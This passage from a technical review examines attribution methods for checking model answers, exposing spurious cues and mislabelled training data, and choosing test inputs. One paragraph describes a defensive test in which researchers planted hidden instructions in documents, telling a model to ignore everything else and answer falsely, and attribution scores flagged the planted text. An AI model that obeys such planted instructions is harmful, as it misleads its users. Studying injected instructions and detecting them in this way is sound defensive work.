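$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w,\, b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} - w \cdot v_i - b \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

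The vector $v_i$ records which sentences were present in run $i$, and $p_i$ is the resulting probability of the statement. The weights $\hat w$ are the scores. The method is close to LIME, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The penalty is suitable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it also keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

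Random removal also works when sentences repeat each other. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting only one changes nothing, so deleting one sentence at a time would give both a score of zero. Random removal sometimes deletes both, which shows the fact's effect. If the fact shifts the fitted quantity by 4, each sentence gets a score of about 2 before the penalty shrinks it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the statement. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.05 counts as 2.3. They used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, similarity of meaning, the model's attention weights and deleting one sentence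 at a time. Attention scores came close to ContextCite for Llama but did poorly for Phi, so a team can't assume they will work on a new model.

The clearest evidence for checking comes from tests in which the researchers inserted hidden instructions into the documents, such as an order to ignore everything else and give a false answer. The inserted text had the highest score in more than 95% of cases. An instruction that controls the answer is bound to be influential, so the level of the score is the right guide here, unlike in Meta's tables.

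The evidence is less direct for ordinary mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the top-scoring sentences back to the Llama model and asked it whether its own statement was correct. The model separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better with these sentences than with the full text. Because a language model did the checking, the experiment doesn't measure how much time a human reader would save or how many errors the reader would catch.

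A reader who checks only the top-scoring passages can also miss one that shows the answer is wrong. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and an amendment on a later page changes it to 90. If the model fails to use the amendment and answers "30 days", deleting the amendment doesn't change the answer, so the amendment scores zero. The reader would then check only the original clause, which appears to confirm the wrong answer.

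Thirty-two extra runs for every statement are expensive in a busy service. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do the removals in advance. A language model has many attention heads, components that each assign weights to earlier words, and only some of these weights reflect what the answer depends on. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ per head and scores a passage $s$ as

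$$\phi_s = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the passage, averaged over the words of the statement. Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs. After that, scoring a statement takes less than half the time of a single run, so the preparation pays for itself after roughly 2,000 statements.

Removing the five words or sentences that AT2 scored highest lowered the probability of the statement about as much as removing those chosen by the method that repeats the removals for every example. AT2 consistently did better than gradients and than attention averaged equally over all heads. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. The same held for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning, when the passages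 included sentences from that reasoning.

AT2 learns from the effects of removing passages, and the test also removes passages, so a good result is partly to be expected. That is acceptable if the reader wants to know how much a statement depended on a passage. But the score doesn't show whether the passage is true, because a false sentence that the model relied on scores as high as a true one.

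## Finding spurious cues and wrong labels in training data

A model can give wrong answers on correct inputs if it learned a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. In the best-known example, attribution scores exposed such a cue in pictures of horses.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes an image's local patterns as a list of numbers. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognized horses accurately. LRP heatmaps for the deep network marked the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

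The researchers then altered images to test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tags, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's response to a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The deep network's response hardly changed when the tag was removed, so it had not learned this cue.

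### Clustering heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the search. Their procedure, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them comparable and cheaper to process.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and group them by spectral clustering.
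4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many distinct groups there are, and show those groups to a person.

In the simplest form of spectral clustering, $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of heatmaps $i$ and $j$, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of $W$, and the eigenvalues come from

$$L = D - W$$

If the heatmaps form $m$ groups with no similarity between groups, $m$ eigenvalues are zero. A little similarity between groups makes all but one of these eigenvalues slightly positive, but a jump still separates them from the rest. For example, four heatmaps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between heatmaps from different pairs, give eigenvalues of 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

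SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. One marked horses and riders, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag, so better evidence for the method comes from the deep network, where SpRAy found a cue they had missed. The network's aeroplane heatmaps included a group that marked the image borders, where software had added padding, mostly plain blue for aeroplanes, to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, but the researchers hadn't noticed the cue when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

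A cue forms a group only if it produces a similar pattern in many heatmaps. The tag probably formed two groups because its position depended on the shape of the picture. A cue that can appear anywhere might not form a group. Safety engineers use similar clustering to sort a network's failures.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites several other successes of attribution scores, including DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's (2021) work on networks that used shortcuts to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It also points out that in many such demonstrations, the researchers knew or suspected the cue beforehand.

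### Planted bugs and human testers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug and checked whether heatmaps revealed them.

| Planted bug | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All birds on a sky background, all dogs on bamboo forest | Heatmap and background | Most methods marked the background |
| 10% of training labels flipped | Heatmaps of one image from networks trained with its right and wrong label | SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 |
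| Trained weights replaced with random ones | Heatmaps before and after | Guided Backpropagation and similar methods missed changes in the upper layers |
| Pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier | Heatmaps from the digit classifier and a clothing classifier | SSIM of 0.41 to 0.92 |

The network with the planted backgrounds classified 97% of pictures correctly when they showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned the cue. For 13 of the 15 attribution methods, the heatmaps had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 with a map that marked only the whole background. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they had done best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. They may have marked a few strong spots instead of the whole background. The paper relies mainly on a second comparison, in which every method scored at least 0.78. But that comparison weights the background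 by the method's own heatmap for a picture without the animal, so a high score partly reflects how consistent the method's heatmaps are with each other.

In the clothing test, as in some of the randomization checks, the heatmaps looked alike, but the rankings of their scores usually differed. For the plain gradient, the SSIM was 0.70 but the rank correlation was 0.001.

The researchers also asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. They firmly rejected models with a random output layer or random training labels, and models shown unfamiliar breeds. They usually said this was because the predictions were wrong.

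Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps, but this is too strong for the model that relied on backgrounds. Its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so participants were not reacting to wrong predictions. On average, they rated it lower than the normal model with gradient heatmaps (2.35 against 3.88) and SmoothGrad (1.98 against 3.77), but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients (3.05 against 2.81). No group judged the models without heatmaps, so some of the doubt may have come from the odd backgrounds themselves.

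The wrong-label test provides little evidence about finding individual mistakes, because the researchers randomized every training label for that model. They also report a median rating of 2 with SmoothGrad, which can't be right if the average was 1.31, as their appendix states, because a median of 2 requires an average of at least 1.5. They probably swapped it with the median of 1 reported for Integrated Gradients.

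### When nobody has named the cue

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. Networks that relied on the cue then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, compared with fewer than 10% for normal networks.

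The next table shows the SSIM between the heatmaps of tagged images and a map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hands: uses tag | Hands: ignores tag | Knees: uses tag | Knees: ignores tag | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
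| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark the tag nearly as much when the network ignores it as when the network uses it. In gradient heatmaps of dog photographs, the match with the tag was even better for the network that ignored it. A printed tag has sharp edges, and edges can stand out in a heatmap even when the network's weights are random. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

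To imitate a person who doesn't know that the tag is a cue, the researchers used images without it and compared heatmaps from a network that relied on the tag with those from a normal network. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. They still conclude that such a person couldn't detect the problem from the heatmaps. A better argument for this conclusion is that retraining alone changes heatmaps, and an engineer with one suspect network has no normal one to compare it with.

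*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. Even if the scores contain the necessary information, they help a human checker only if that person can recognize it.

A study with 200 participants, half of whom had trained a model before, suggests that people often can't detect a model's reliance on spurious cues from heatmaps. Participants rated whether they would recommend a model, and only some were told about possible spurious cues. Among those who hadn't been told, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps and 4 with predictions alone, so the heatmaps raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the model. The median with SmoothGrad was also 3 among those who had been told.

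Informed participants rejected the faulty model only when shown TCAV results, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, so the user has to think of the cue before testing for it.

Attribution scores are thus better for confirming a suspected spurious cue than for discovering one. A more direct way to confirm that a model relies on a tag is to add the tag to other images and see whether the predictions change, as both research groups did.

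Scores can still raise a suspicion if someone computes them for cases that contain the cue and for the class associated with it. If a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, an engineer who looks at ten of them at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. If only one picture in a hundred has it, the chance is 10%. Clustering the heatmaps of an entire training set avoids relying on a small random sample, which helps explain why SpRAy found a cue that nobody suspected.

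### A cue that is missing from the case

Sometimes a network makes an error because a spurious cue it learned is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network trained to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the training images that contained sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one such image, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square was the problem.

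A small function shows why. Let $s$ be 1 if a sheep is visible and $p$ be 1 if the red square is present, and let the network answer "sheep" when

$$f(s, p) = s + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 0.5) - 2$$

is positive. A sheep with the square gets 4, and a sheep without it gets −1, so the network calls the second one a cow. With "no square" as the reference, all four methods give $p$ a score of zero in the second case, as they did for feature $c$ in the worked example on checking priority. A reference with the square present would give a replacement score of −5, but only an engineer who already knew about the square would choose it.

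The square does appear in the training images, so the paper scores those instead. For a training example $z_i$ and a test case $z$, the score is

$$S_i = \cos\left( \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z_i),\ \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z) \right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for its loss. A positive score means that a small training step on $z_i$ would also reduce the error on $z$. The method then takes the gradient of $S_i$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which shows where in that image the influence comes from. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the pixel scores marked the square.

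The numerical evidence is less direct. In a second experiment, the researchers added a patch to some of the dog images in a small training set, varying the share from 0% to 100%, then tested the network on ship images with the same patch. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network classified more of the ships as dogs, and more of the top-scoring training pixels fell inside the patch. But the test images also contained the patch, so ordinary feature scores might have revealed it too.

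A more general test used 1,000 pairs of training and test images. One training step on the highest-scoring 10% of a training image's pixels reduced the test image's loss by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%, so the scores do identify influential pixels.

### Scoring training examples to find wrong labels

A feature score explains a network's output, and the network does not receive the training label as input. For a given network, the heatmap for "dog" is therefore the same whether the image is labeled "dog" or "bird". A wrong label can affect the heatmap only by changing the weights during training, and one label among thousands usually changes them very little. This probably explains why flipped labels were so hard to see in the 2020 experiments.

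Scoring whole training examples works better because the loss compares the output with the recorded label. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the weights. A training step of size $\eta$ on that example reduces its own loss by about

$$\eta\, \|g_i\|^2$$

This is a simple form of self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's error for that same example. Suppose a two-class network gives a picture a 95% probability of being a dog. The gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 0.05 if the label is "dog" and 0.95 if it is "bird". The self-influence is $(0.95/0.05)^2 = 361$ times higher with the wrong label, so the picture moves towards the top of the list.

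Adebayo and colleagues tested ranking by self-influence on 50 examples. They had to check 11% of the training set on average to find the wrong labels, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, whereas checking in random order takes half the set on average to reach a given image. The test was small, but it supports using self-influence scores, unlike feature scores, to estimate the chance of error $p_i$ in the checking formula.

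Correct but unusual examples can also have high self-influence, so a high rank is a reason to check a label, not to change it automatically. If the network has memorized a wrong label by the end of training, the example's gradient is small and it may not stand out. Adding up scores from several training checkpoints reduces this problem.

The cosine score from the sheep experiment can't rank examples by self-influence, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. Dividing by the gradient's length removes the information that singles out a wrong label. That division also makes the score better at finding training images that resemble a particular test case, since examples with unusually large gradients no longer rank near the top for every test case.

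### Proposing cues and testing them

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) find spurious cues in text classifiers without attribution scores. They use a language model to propose cues, then edit the text to test whether the classifier depends on them. Their main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The system repaired faulty programs and merged duplicates, which left 172 patterns. It kept those with a statistically significant link to a label in two separate parts of the data, then selected the best ten. GPT-4o edited examples to remove each pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and a second language model checked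 the edits. The system counted a pattern as confirmed if the edits lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by a large enough and statistically significant amount.

It confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older language models trained as classifiers. The largest effect was for pairs that share more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 15 percentage points.

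The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label failed the test for both classifiers, probably because there were too few examples to establish significance. It had "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second, and it appears in only 1% of contradictions. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns confirmed for BERT. This makes the pattern a poor example of the general point Ravuru and Srivastava take it to prove, which is true, that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it.

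Earlier papers had already described several of the MNLI cues, and GPT-4o's training data may have included those descriptions, so rediscovering these cues is weaker evidence that the system would find an unknown one. The system also can't find cues that are hard to express as a short program, such as a writing style.

An intervention shows that a classifier uses a feature, but not that the feature is spurious. On a collection of online comments, the system confirmed all ten of its patterns. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66 points or more. Insults are a valid sign of a toxic comment, so someone who understands the task still has to decide which confirmed patterns are faults.

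Retraining using the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65% on HANS, a test designed so that relying on shared words fails. For the comments, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59% to 72%, about the same as an earlier method had achieved with groups labelled by hand.

### Using attribution to repair a known fault

Once engineers know the cue, attribution scores can help them decide which part of the network to change. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start with an image $\tilde x$ that contains the cue and a cleaned copy $x$. They apply Integrated Gradients to the network's internal layers, using $\tilde x$ as the reference. Because of completeness, the scores $M_i^l$ in every layer $l$ have the same total:

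$$\sum_i M_i^l = f(x) - f(\tilde x)$$

This makes the layers comparable. The method weights the scores by the direction in which an edit would change each layer and selects the layer with the largest result. It then adjusts that layer's weights so that the image with the cue produces the same activations as the clean one. It repeats these steps until the gap between the two outputs is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

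Yang and colleagues tested the repair on a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to associate coloured patches with benign lesions. It recognized 87.5% of benign lesions in images with a patch but only 61.5% in images without one, a gap of 26 points. Repairing the network with ten cleaned images reduced the gap to 1.5 points. Editing only the last layer left a gap of 4.5 points, so choosing the layer by attribution helped. The ten-image repair narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy on images with patches to 62.5%. Accuracy on the others stayed at about 61%, so the repaired network still misclassifies almost four in ten benign lesions.

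## Choosing test inputs: where to alter a case and which cases to examine

Testers can look for a model's failures without suspecting a particular cue or fault. They can alter cases until the model gets them wrong, or select a few cases from a large collection for a person to examine. Researchers have tried using attribution scores for both.

### Altering a case where the scores are high

The tool described in *XMutant* alters a case over and over:

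1. Run the model on the case, and stop if it fails.
2. Convert the case into parts that mean something to people. A film review becomes a list of words, a handwritten digit becomes a set of control points for the curves that draw it, and a test road becomes a set of control points along its centre line.
3. Compute attribution scores and combine them into one weight per part.
4. Pick a part at random, giving parts with larger weights a better chance.
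5. Alter that part slightly, turn the parts back into an ordinary case, and return to step 1.

Moving a control point bends a pen stroke, so the result usually still looks like handwriting, whereas changing single pixels tends to add specks that no pen would make.

For a digit, the tool assigns each pixel to a nearby control point. If $C_k$ is the set of pixels assigned to point $k$, which lies at $p_k$, and $H(p)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $p$, then the point's weight $w_k$ and its target $c_k$ are

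$$w_k = \sum_{p \in C_k} \frac{H(p)}{\max(1,\, \|p - p_k\|)}, \qquad c_k = \frac{\sum_{p \in C_k} H(p)\, p}{\sum_{p \in C_k} H(p)}$$

Suppose a control point at (10, 10) has two hot pixels near it, with values of 0.9 at (12, 10) and 0.3 at (10, 14). The point's weight is 0.9/2 + 0.3/4 = 0.525. The tool moves the point toward (11.5, 11), the centre of the heat around it.

The tool alters a review by replacing a word with a synonym or by using "and" to add a synonym after an adjective or adverb. LIME and Integrated Gradients produce signed scores, so with these methods the tool adds synonyms only to words that count against the current prediction. In a review that the model rates as negative, it might turn "charming" into "charming and delightful" but would not add a synonym to "dull".

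In the driving trials, each test is a simulated drive in which a network steers from camera images. The tool makes a heatmap for every frame. When it chooses which control point of the road to move left or right, it gives more weight to points followed by a stretch where the heatmaps change a lot from frame to frame.

The comparison tool, DeepJanus, picks both the part and the direction uniformly at random and uses steps of the same size. The model handled every case correctly at the start, and the table shows the share that had failed by the end of each trial.

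| Trial | Random mutation | Scores choose the location | Scores choose location and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 film reviews, 100 steps | 32% | 56% | 76% |
| 1,977 digits, 1,000 steps | 70% | 76–82% | 92–99% |
| 55 roads, 30 steps | 84% | 91–95% | 89–95% |

The ranges cover different attribution methods and, for digits, two ways of weighting the control points. In the reviews row, SmoothGrad gave 56%, while LIME and Integrated Gradients each gave 76%, so the difference may be due to the attribution method as well as the use of signs.

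For digits, choosing the direction made much more difference than choosing the location, especially early on. After 200 steps, random mutation had caused failures in 15% of cases. Choosing only the location by score raised this to 21–27%, and choosing the direction as well raised it to 60–77%.

An altered digit can also turn into a different digit, in which case the network's new answer may be right. Ten people looked at a sample of 200 misclassified digits. They recognized about 90% of XMutant's as digits of some kind, but only about 70% as the original digit. At that rate, the 99% in the table corresponds to about 69% genuine failures. Random mutation did worse on both measures, and its results worsened with more steps, so XMutant still leads after the correction.

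### The missing control

None of these trials tested XMutant with a scrambled heatmap. The researchers could have shuffled the scores among the control points, or taken them from a network with random weights, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of XMutant's performance depends on information in the scores about the network, and how much any other consistent rule for altering cases would achieve.

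This matters most for the digits, because random directions partly cancel out. The steps had random lengths between 0 and 1.2. In 100 steps, each control point of a digit with 13 points moves about eight times. Eight moves in random directions typically take a point about 2 units from its start, since the mean squared step is 0.48 and $\sqrt{8 \times 0.48} = 1.96$. Eight moves in one direction take it about 4.8 units. A tool that chose an arbitrary direction for each point and kept to it would therefore distort digits much faster than DeepJanus, without computing any scores.

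XMutant's directions are less steady than that because it recomputes the heatmap after every step. But the centre of the heat probably stays in roughly the same place between steps. A heatmap from an untrained network might put it there too, since such heatmaps often trace an object's outline.

The driving trials come closer to a control. In one version the tool moved the road towards the side with more heat, in another towards the side with less, and in a third it chose the side at random. These are the failure rates averaged over the three attribution methods:

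| Side chosen | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| More heat | 67% | 93% |
| Less heat | 71% | 90% |
| Random | 68% | 94% |
| Random mutation (DeepJanus) | 51% | 84% |

The heatmaps thus gave no useful information about direction. All three versions did better than random mutation, so weighting the locations may have helped. However, a sharp bend changes the camera images as well as the heatmaps, so comparing the raw images from frame to frame might have picked the same stretches of road. The evidence is also thin, since the difference between 95% and 84% after 30 steps is about six roads out of 55. In the tests of how soon failures appeared, the advantage over random mutation was statistically significant in five of the nine driving configurations, none of which used Integrated Gradients.

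XMutant finds failures in fewer steps than uniformly random mutation, and on digits the gain is large. This is enough reason to use the tool, but it doesn't show that alterations do the most harm where scores are high. A tester could check that by trying the alterations directly. With 13 control points and eight directions, finding the most damaging move takes 104 runs of the model per step, while a gradient heatmap takes one backward pass. This is practical for a small digit network. In driving, where each run is a full simulation, heatmaps add little to the time a step takes, but direct trials would multiply it.

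### Sorting failures by their heatmaps

When a test produces hundreds of failures, engineers have to work out what causes them. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) proposes grouping the failing images so that engineers can look at a few from each group. The team developed this method, HUDD, with IEE, a company whose products monitor drivers and passengers. HUDD resembles the clustering of heatmaps to find spurious cues, but it clusters only the images that the network got wrong, and it can use heatmaps of the network's internal layers.

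HUDD uses LRP to compute the relevance of every neuron in a layer for each failing image, and rescales the values to a common range. The distance between images $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a, b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left( H_a(i,j) - H_b(i,j) \right)^2}$$

where $H_a(i,j)$ is the rescaled relevance of one neuron for image $a$. The software starts with every image in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union increases the variation within clusters least. It stops at the point where more clusters would no longer reduce the average distance within clusters by much. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

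For a network that classifies where a driver is looking, two clusters contained eyes with the pupil barely visible, and two others contained eyes whose angle was near the boundary between two classes. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the developers had not defined a class. This last finding is especially useful because adding more training images under the existing labels would not have solved the problem.

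If engineers look at five images per cluster, they have far fewer to inspect:

| Network's task | Failing images | Clusters | Share of images to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Detecting glasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |

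This saves time only if the images in a cluster failed for the same reason. Fahmy and colleagues checked this for three of the networks, using images from simulators that record the parameters used to make each picture. They listed parameter values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on a class boundary. A cluster matched a plausible cause if one of these parameters varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failures, and if the parameter's average in the cluster was close to a listed value. Matches were found for 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 15 of 17 head position clusters, and 8 of 14 clusters for open or closed eyes.

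The second condition is lenient for gaze. The class boundaries are 45 degrees apart, and "close" means within a quarter of that distance, or about 11 degrees, so half of all possible angles qualify. The first condition is harder to satisfy by chance, but grouping the images by appearance alone might also satisfy it, and Fahmy and colleagues did not test that here.

HUDD can also choose which unlabelled images to label for retraining. It assigns new images to the clusters by heatmap distance, and engineers label only those closest to known failures. In all six networks, retraining on these images gave higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of images chosen without HUDD, but the lead over the better of two such baselines was only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. For facial landmarks, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 75.2% with HUDD and to 73.8% with the better baseline. Most of the improvement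 therefore came from the new training images rather than from using heatmaps to choose them.

### General image features against heatmaps

The same group later tested the alternative that the first study had left out. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of clustering failures. One starting point was SAFE, the group's other method, which does not use the failing network. It passes the images through VGG-16, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and groups the images by the resulting visual features.

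Each of the 99 pipelines combined one of 11 sources of features, one of three options for reducing the number of features, and one of three clustering algorithms. Two of the sources were heatmaps, one of LRP scores for the input pixels and the other of HUDD's scores for an internal layer, so 18 pipelines used heatmaps. None of these 18 used HUDD's original clustering algorithm, which the researchers dropped after it did poorly in a preliminary test on one network.

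To know the right answer, Attaoui and colleagues planted faults. They took images that a network classified correctly and added noise, blur, darkness or a change of scale until it failed. For head position they also drew masks, hands, sunglasses and eyeglasses on the faces, and for a network that monitors the back seat of a car they added unfamiliar objects. Across six networks this made 29 combinations of network and fault. The purity of a cluster $C$ is the share of its images that have its most common planted fault:

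$$P_C = \max_f \frac{|C_f|}{|C|}$$

Here $C_f$ is the set of images in the cluster with fault $f$. A pipeline covered a fault if at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster had that fault.

The 18 heatmap pipelines had an average purity of 42.8% to 63.1% and covered 4.2% to 76.7% of the faults. The best ones used UMAP, which compresses the features while keeping similar images close together, and DBSCAN, which treats dense groups of points as clusters. The next table compares sources of features, all using UMAP and DBSCAN.

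| Source of features | Average purity | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on general photographs | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16, trained on general photographs | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Inception-V3, trained on general photographs | 90.7% | 100% |
| HUDD's internal heatmaps | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| LRP heatmaps of the input | 60.4% | 65.0% |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the VGG-16 pipeline, mainly because it handled rare faults best. They suggest that heatmaps fail to group images whose faults affect the whole image. For example, two equally blurred photographs end up in separate clusters if the network relies on the mouth in one and the eyes in the other, because their heatmaps differ.

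That explanation fits the low purity better than the coverage. All four faults planted for the gaze network affected the whole image, yet the best HUDD pipeline covered them all. Half the faults planted for the head-position network were local, and the pipeline covered only three-quarters of that network's faults. Heatmaps evidently can respond to blur or noise, though they also reflect much else.

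The planted faults were easy to see, which also favoured general image features. Attaoui and colleagues therefore ran the pipelines on failures that the networks already had, such as gaze angles near a class boundary, for the three networks whose simulator settings were known. A HUDD pipeline had the highest purity on these failures, at 92%, compared with 87% for the VGG-16 pipeline, but it covered only 91% of the known causes, while the VGG-16 pipeline covered all of them. A network trained on photographs may extract similar features from two eyes near different class boundaries, so it makes sense that heatmaps from the failing network would separate them more cleanly.

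An inconsistency in the paper weakens the case against heatmaps. Its summary of the best pipelines lists the same HUDD pipeline at 99% purity and 96% coverage on planted faults in these three networks, but the detailed results average about 66% purity and 75% coverage. If the higher figures were right, heatmaps would be almost as good as general features. The summary is more likely to be wrong, because the discussion of the results matches the lower figures.

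The time saved also depends on the number of clusters. The VGG-16 pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 faults it covered, or about six per fault. Attaoui and colleagues estimated a 91% saving, assuming that viewing a whole cluster as an animation takes no longer than viewing one image. If an engineer instead looked at five images per cluster, as in the HUDD calculation, they would view up to 870 of the 1,990 images with planted faults, a saving of about 56%. A different clustering algorithm with the same VGG-16 features produced just 19 clusters, but these covered only 17 of the 29 faults.

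An engineer sorting failures should therefore start with general image features. They don't require access to the failing network, and according to the detailed figures, engineers can find more of the causes with them than with heatmaps. Heatmaps are worth trying on failures that look alike but seem to have different causes.

### Covering the important neurons

A failure can be clustered only after someone knows that the network was wrong, which usually requires a label. A tester with a million unlabelled cases and money to label a thousand must choose which ones to label. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepImportance, a method that measures how thoroughly a set of cases exercises a network. It adapts an idea from ordinary software testing, where testers record which lines or branches of a program their tests have run.

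DeepImportance scores neurons instead of input features. It runs LRP on the training cases, adds up the relevance of each neuron in a chosen layer, and keeps the $m$ neurons with the highest totals. For each of these it sorts the activations seen in training into clusters, such as "low" and "high". Every case then corresponds to one combination of clusters, namely the one whose centres lie closest to the case's activations. If neuron $n$ has $k_n$ clusters, the coverage of a set of cases $Y$ is

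$$\mathrm{IDC}(Y) = \frac{R(Y)}{k_1 k_2 \cdots k_m}$$

where $R(Y)$ is the number of different combinations that the cases reach. With two neurons that have two clusters each, there are four combinations, and a test set that reaches three of them has a coverage of 75%. A tester would then look for a case that reaches the fourth.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons. The networks in the experiments had between 64 and 486 combinations with six neurons, and up to 69,984 with 12. A set of 10,000 test images could cover at most 14% of those 69,984 combinations. The coverage of two test sets is comparable only if the tester uses the same network, layer and $m$ for both.

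Gerasimou and colleagues first checked that their method finds important neurons. They altered the most relevant pixels of each image and measured how much the activations changed. In one digit network, the activations of the selected neurons changed by 4.79 on average, compared with 1.09 for randomly chosen neurons. Some of this difference was to be expected, because LRP chose both the pixels and the neurons, and it assigns more relevance to neurons with large activations, which can decrease more.

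They then added noisy copies of the images to the test set. With six neurons in the same network, coverage was 65.8% when the noise fell on the most relevant 2% of pixels and 64.2% when it fell on random pixels. With ten neurons, it was 18.1% and 16.9%. Coverage thus responds slightly to changes in features that the network uses. The network's confidence was also lower on the sets with noise in relevant pixels, so its outputs already distinguished the two kinds of noise.

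High coverage does little to identify which cases the network gets wrong. Suppose a two-class network is 99% confident about case A, which reaches a new combination, and 51% confident about case B, which reaches one that earlier cases have covered. A tester who wants to increase coverage labels A. But if the network's confidence is accurate, it has a 1% chance of being wrong about A and a 49% chance of being wrong about B, so B is the better choice for finding a failure. When none of the remaining cases reaches a new combination, the tester cannot use coverage to choose among them.

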